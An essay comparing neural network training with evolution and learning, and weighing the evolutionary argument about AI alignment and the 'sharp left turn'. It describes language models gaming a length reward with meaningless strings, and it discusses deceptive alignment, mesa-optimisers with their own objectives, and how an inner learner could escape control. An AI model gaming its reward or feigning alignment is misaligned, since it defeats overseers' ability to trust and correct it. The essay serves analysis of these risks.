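In reinforcement learning, too, the designer controls the score but not how the agent earns it, and agents trained by gradient descent also exploit flaws in the score. Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradient descent. They rewarded a language model only for giving answers close to the length of the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earned a high reward. Models trained with the evolution strategy earned about as much without doing this. The GRPO models stopped when the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, which the evolution strategy had not needed.

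Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. GRPO tries random choices at every word, which creates many chances to find a trick. An evolution strategy also favours weights that still score well after random changes, which rules out tricks that depend on precise weights. Both reasons are plausible, but the evidence comes from one task and one model, with four runs for each setting. The second reason also applies only to fragile tricks. A model that gives meaningless short answers across a wide range of weights would score well under an evolution strategy too. The falling creatures and the empty list came from evolutionary algorithms, so search does not prevent such tricks in general.

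The kind of feedback matters more than whether the method computes a gradient. When gradient descent trains a model to reproduce correct answers, each example specifies the correct output, so an empty list in place of a sorted one counts as an error. The model can still learn the wrong rule from its examples, but deleting the answer file doesn't reduce its error. When the only feedback is a score for the result, search and gradient descent both favour whatever raises that score. In either case, the designer can test the finished agent on problems not used in its selection or training, as Pelleriti and colleagues did with the hidden tests.

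## Whether training a neural network is more like evolution or like learning

Engineers use the term "supervised learning" for training a network by gradient descent to reproduce correct answers. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate. A newborn animal already has wiring that selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and learning adds to it. A network usually starts with random weights, so its training has to provide both what an animal inherits and what an animal learns.

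The comparison matters because people use it to make predictions about AI. Some expect trained systems to repeat parts of human evolution, including a sudden rise in abilities and a failure to pursue what the process selected for. Others think training differs too much from evolution for these predictions to follow.

### Three versions of the comparison

| In animals | Training as evolution | Training as learning | Training as both |
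|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers' design work | Gradient descent and design work |
| The genome | The trained weights | The code that engineers write | The code and part of what the weights hold |
| Learning within a lifetime | Whatever the trained network works out while it runs | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |

Evan Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Byrnes prefers to compare it with learning in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In his view, engineers take the place of natural selection, which makes the process intelligent design. Zador holds that training plays the role of both evolution and learning.

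Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly, much as learning adjusts the connections in an animal's brain. Selection, by contrast, changes genomes, which affect the brain's connections only through development.

Training also resembles learning in how often feedback arrives. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that a human brain changes at least twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Selection acts once in that time. Gradient descent also makes many small changes, but its feedback is richer than an animal's. A language model learning to predict text, for example, receives the correct answer for every word.

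Training differs from both evolution and learning in how much it can pass on. A language model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, about 21 times what the human genome can hold. Engineers can copy all the weights into a new system, while animals pass on far less through their genes. Zador notes that transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for learning another, usually carries over most or all of the connections.

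The best argument for comparing training with evolution is that both can produce a separate learner. Selection produced brains that learn after birth. Most networks' weights stop changing when training ends, but the networks may still learn in a weaker sense. The networks that Lange and Sprekeler trained could explore two options and remember the rewards without any change in their weights. A language model can similarly use new information in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time.

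Training therefore works more like learning, but it has to supply knowledge that animals get from both sources.

### Why Byrnes rejects the evolutionary version

Byrnes argues against one forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can master new subjects as people do. In this forecast, an automated search does most of the design work and produces a learning algorithm that its programmers don't understand. The algorithm then learns without further help from the search.

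Engineers have rarely copied nature by imitating evolution. To build a machine with flapping wings, they studied wings and aerodynamics and tested their designs, rather than breeding generations of machines. Byrnes adds that people also designed every well-known learning algorithm, even if they left a few settings to automated search.

Automated search works best for programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles but may take weeks to run. If each trial takes months, a search gets too few results to design a learner from nothing.

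A search might also produce knowledge instead of the ability to learn. If it favours systems that correctly answer questions about a biology textbook, a system can succeed either by learning from the book or by already knowing its contents. The more a system knows at the start, the less it gains from being able to learn. This problem was largely absent in evolution because a genome can't hold much knowledge about the world.

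Byrnes considered this part of the argument the weakest, and language models are a partial counterexample. Training gives them a lot of knowledge and some ability to use new information in the context window. Byrnes acknowledged this about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but thought it could not keep building on what it worked out without further training.

### The alignment argument from human evolution

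Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Several researchers cite human evolution as a warning about it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants.
2. Humans nevertheless pursue other things.
3. Training a neural network is similar in the relevant ways.
4. A trained system may therefore pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

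Hubinger and colleagues developed the vocabulary for this. They call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it searches for options that score well on an objective of its own. Engineers choose the base objective, which gradient descent uses to adjust the network. The network's own objective may lead to the same behaviour as the base objective during training but to different behaviour afterwards. Inner alignment is the problem of preventing that mismatch.

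A failure of inner alignment differs from the failures in the previous section, such as the creatures that fell over, where the score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. Even if the score measures exactly what they want, the system may still pursue something else. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a network understands the base objective and does well on it only as a means to its own ends. They do not think every trained network is a mesa-optimiser.

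Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that alignment is extremely difficult, uses human evolution as his main precedent in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Selection applied a simple criterion for a very long time without producing people who consciously pursue it. He also gives a reason to expect abilities to extend further than good goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which training can correct. But if a goal produces the right behaviour in every training situation, nothing in training will reveal that it differs from the intended one.

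Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects an AI system's abilities to extend far beyond its training at some point, perhaps suddenly, while its earlier good behaviour does not carry over. This is the "sharp left turn" in the title of Pope's essay.

### Selection for fitness and what humans want

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the first premise on the grounds that evolution is not a person and has no goals. But a training score is not a person either, and the argument requires only that some variants left more descendants than others. Selection was not trying to maximise the fitness of the species, since relative fitness, as used in Price's equation, always averages 1 and so cannot increase for a species as a whole.

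The second premise is true of people's motives. People use contraception, and in most countries women average fewer than the roughly 2.1 children needed to keep the population steady. Byrnes remarks in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that if people explicitly wanted to spread their genes, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, whose replies Byrnes summarises, point out that humans have not gone extinct. Most people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. This claim about results is compatible with the second premise, because a species can flourish even if none of its members cares about genetic fitness.

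Pope also argues that nobody evolved to care about genetic fitness because early humans had no concept of it. They therefore could not differ in how much they valued it, and selection cannot act on a trait that does not vary. Hubinger and colleagues argue similarly that early humans could not see or hear anything that revealed the existence of DNA, so to care about their genes they would have had to inherit a detailed model of them. A liking for food requires much less, because the senses detect food.

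Humans are a poor precedent for language models because early humans could not understand what evolution was selecting for, whereas language models can learn about their developers' goals from training data. A model could still understand a goal without adopting it. Deceptive alignment is possible only if a system understands the training objective, so this understanding removes one obstacle to alignment but also one to deception.

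### Whether training is similar enough

Pope mainly attacks the third premise. Each modern person learns afresh from modern surroundings, with much the same innate rewards as ancient foragers had. In Pope's terms, ancient and modern humans come from different training runs. The differences between them therefore do not show how one trained system would behave in a new environment, whereas the usual worry is that such a system would behave differently there.

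The writer Zvi Mowshowitz does not find this very reassuring. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that developers will also keep training new systems, on new data and with new methods. If goals depend so heavily on the details of each run, the next run may also produce unwelcome goals.

Pope also attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. Brains learn far faster than genomes evolve, but for most of history nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let humans pass some of it on. If each brain makes 1.2 billion changes and only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, about 120,000 changes are still kept for each generation of selection. This figure is very rough, because it treats one change in a brain as equivalent to one generation of selection.

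AI developers, Pope argues, have no comparable reserve of wasted learning. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas evolution starts billions of learners and discards them. The experiment in which Gupta and colleagues evolved simulated bodies did have two levels, with a new controller for every body, but developers do not build language models that way. To repeat the human case, they would have to do three things:

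- create an inner learner whose own training signal leaves out the intended goals;
- give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process;
- let it run without supervision.

Mowshowitz replied that these conditions are stricter than necessary, because an inner learner could escape control if it were merely better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, and supervision could exist but fail. Pope answered that the list describes only how the human sharp left turn could recur for the same reasons, not every way alignment could fail.

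In comments on *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another copy of Pope's essay, Byrnes thinks the AI industry as a whole could meet the conditions. Many companies start new training runs, some with little concern for safety. Other companies copy whichever methods do best on benchmarks. This copying is a weak outer process around the powerful inner process of each training run.

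Culture may also be an incomplete explanation. Archer fish learn to shoot by watching one another, so passing on learned behaviour is not enough to start a technological civilisation. Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that people must also judge which ideas make sense and keep building on the good ones. An AI system that could do all of this without human help might advance suddenly, even though earlier systems already had access to human culture.

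The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. Mowshowitz argues that if human abilities had grown steadily and humans had consciously pursued fitness, people would surely have found that reassuring, so the actual history should be at least somewhat worrying. Pope replies that an observation supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes the observation more likely. If culture would have caused the sudden jump in human abilities anyway, the jump does not show that powerful learners in general tend to make one. This reply is valid, but its strength depends on how well culture explains the jump.

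Pope does not rule out rapid progress by other routes, such as AI systems that speed up AI research. AlphaEvolve, for example, has already shortened Gemini's training. Faster research alone would not be a sharp left turn in Soares's sense, because that also requires alignment to fail as abilities grow.

### The bottleneck as a reason for optimism

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, drew a more hopeful lesson from the genomic bottleneck in a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021. Because so little knowledge passes through the genome, each person has to relearn much of what their parents knew. Ngo argued that this made humans better at unfamiliar tasks and more "agentic", roughly meaning more inclined to pursue goals. Humans also evolved while struggling to survive, not while solving mathematics problems. Training a neural network involves neither this bottleneck nor a struggle to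 survive, so it might produce systems that understand the world better than people do but are less inclined to act on that understanding.

Yudkowsky accepted both differences but not the conclusion. A system that learns to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. Yudkowsky thinks proving theorems and achieving things in the world also have more in common than Ngo assumed.

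Readers of the debate questioned the bottleneck. One objected that most of the genome has no function, so evolution could have passed on more knowledge if that had been useful. Another replied that the real obstacle is that a brain cannot write what it has learned into the genome. Ngo then explained that "bottleneck" was meant to cover the difficulty of getting knowledge from the parents' brains into the genome, getting it out again into the child's brain, and maintaining a larger genome. Ngo added that the claim would be wrong if the main reason evolution did not pass on more knowledge were that it would not help.

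However, a bottleneck does not automatically produce a better learner. The compressed networks of Shuvaev and colleagues started with more skill but learned no faster. An AI system without a bottleneck need not be passive either. Developers can train a model to act, and they have since trained language models to carry out long tasks as agents.

### What remains of the warning

The fourth step of the argument remains even if training is compared with learning, because people do not simply pursue their innate rewards either. Pope gives the example of a button that would produce the greatest possible reward in a person's brain but kill someone they love. Most people would not press it, because although they learned to care about their family partly through reward, they now value the family itself.

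Pope finds this kind of mismatch less alarming, because a person's values are usually clearly connected to what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without dogs, however powerful that person becomes. In an earlier essay, when judging how a system's values relate to its training, Pope gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and about 4% to human evolution. Pope later shifted much of the weight to experiments on neural networks.

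Byrnes is less reassured and replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them a learning algorithm and sensible innate rewards, tests them in Africa and leaves. Ev returns today and finds ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception and drugs that suppress hunger. The original tests could have been sound and still missed all of this, because people invented these options afterwards.

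The story treats training as learning, with Ev in the position of the engineers, but keeps the warning. Engineers could do better than Ev, who was absent for 100,000 years, because they can inspect a system, correct it and train it again. How much this helps depends on whether they can still understand what the system is doing after it starts to invent things they did not foresee.

The human case therefore shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a learner that wants another. It is a single case with several unusual features, so it is weak evidence of how often this will happen in training.

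### Zador's prediction about scaling

In 2019, Zador doubted that larger versions of existing methods would match even simple animals. Networks could beat people at chess and Go but could not approach a four-year-old's language, reasoning or common sense. No machine could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. Zador proposed the intelligence of a mouse as a sensible first goal, and thought human intelligence might be only a small step beyond it.

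Reasoning has advanced in a different order in AI than in evolution, since nobody first had to build an artificial mouse. Byrnes describes how, by January 2025, developers were already building systems such as AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs and uses software to check them. AlphaEvolve has since beaten the best published solutions to some mathematical problems.

Byrnes thinks that, in addition to scaling, developers trained models such as OpenAI's o1 by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, which made the models better at new problems in science and mathematics. Zador may therefore have been right to doubt that scaling alone would be enough. But he also claimed that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities, which now looks much less likely. Language models consist of many simple connected units, as brains do, but engineers did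 not copy the models' wiring from any animal.

The success of these models does not show that a learner can start with nothing. Engineers choose a network's structure, and some structures make learning much easier. Zador's example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across a whole image and so does not have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of it. Its design drew on studies of the visual cortex. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains knowledge people gathered over many generations.

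Zador argued for innate structure largely on the grounds of speed, since a colt has only hours to learn to walk. Training can replace inherited wiring if it supplies enough examples beforehand. But a system may still need something like a colt's wiring to learn as much as a colt does from as little experience.

Mathematical proofs cannot test Zador's claims about building nests, stalking prey and loading dishwashers. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Zador quotes, suggested that perception and movement are hard to reproduce because they evolved over a billion years, whereas abstract thought has had perhaps less than 100,000. Text also contains little information about the forces and timing that a movement requires, and a robot's trials take longer than checking a proof. A good test would be to train a robot by general methods and see whether it could load the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen.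 If it succeeded after millions of practice runs elsewhere, training would have replaced inherited wiring for that task. To match a young animal, it would also have to learn from very little practice.
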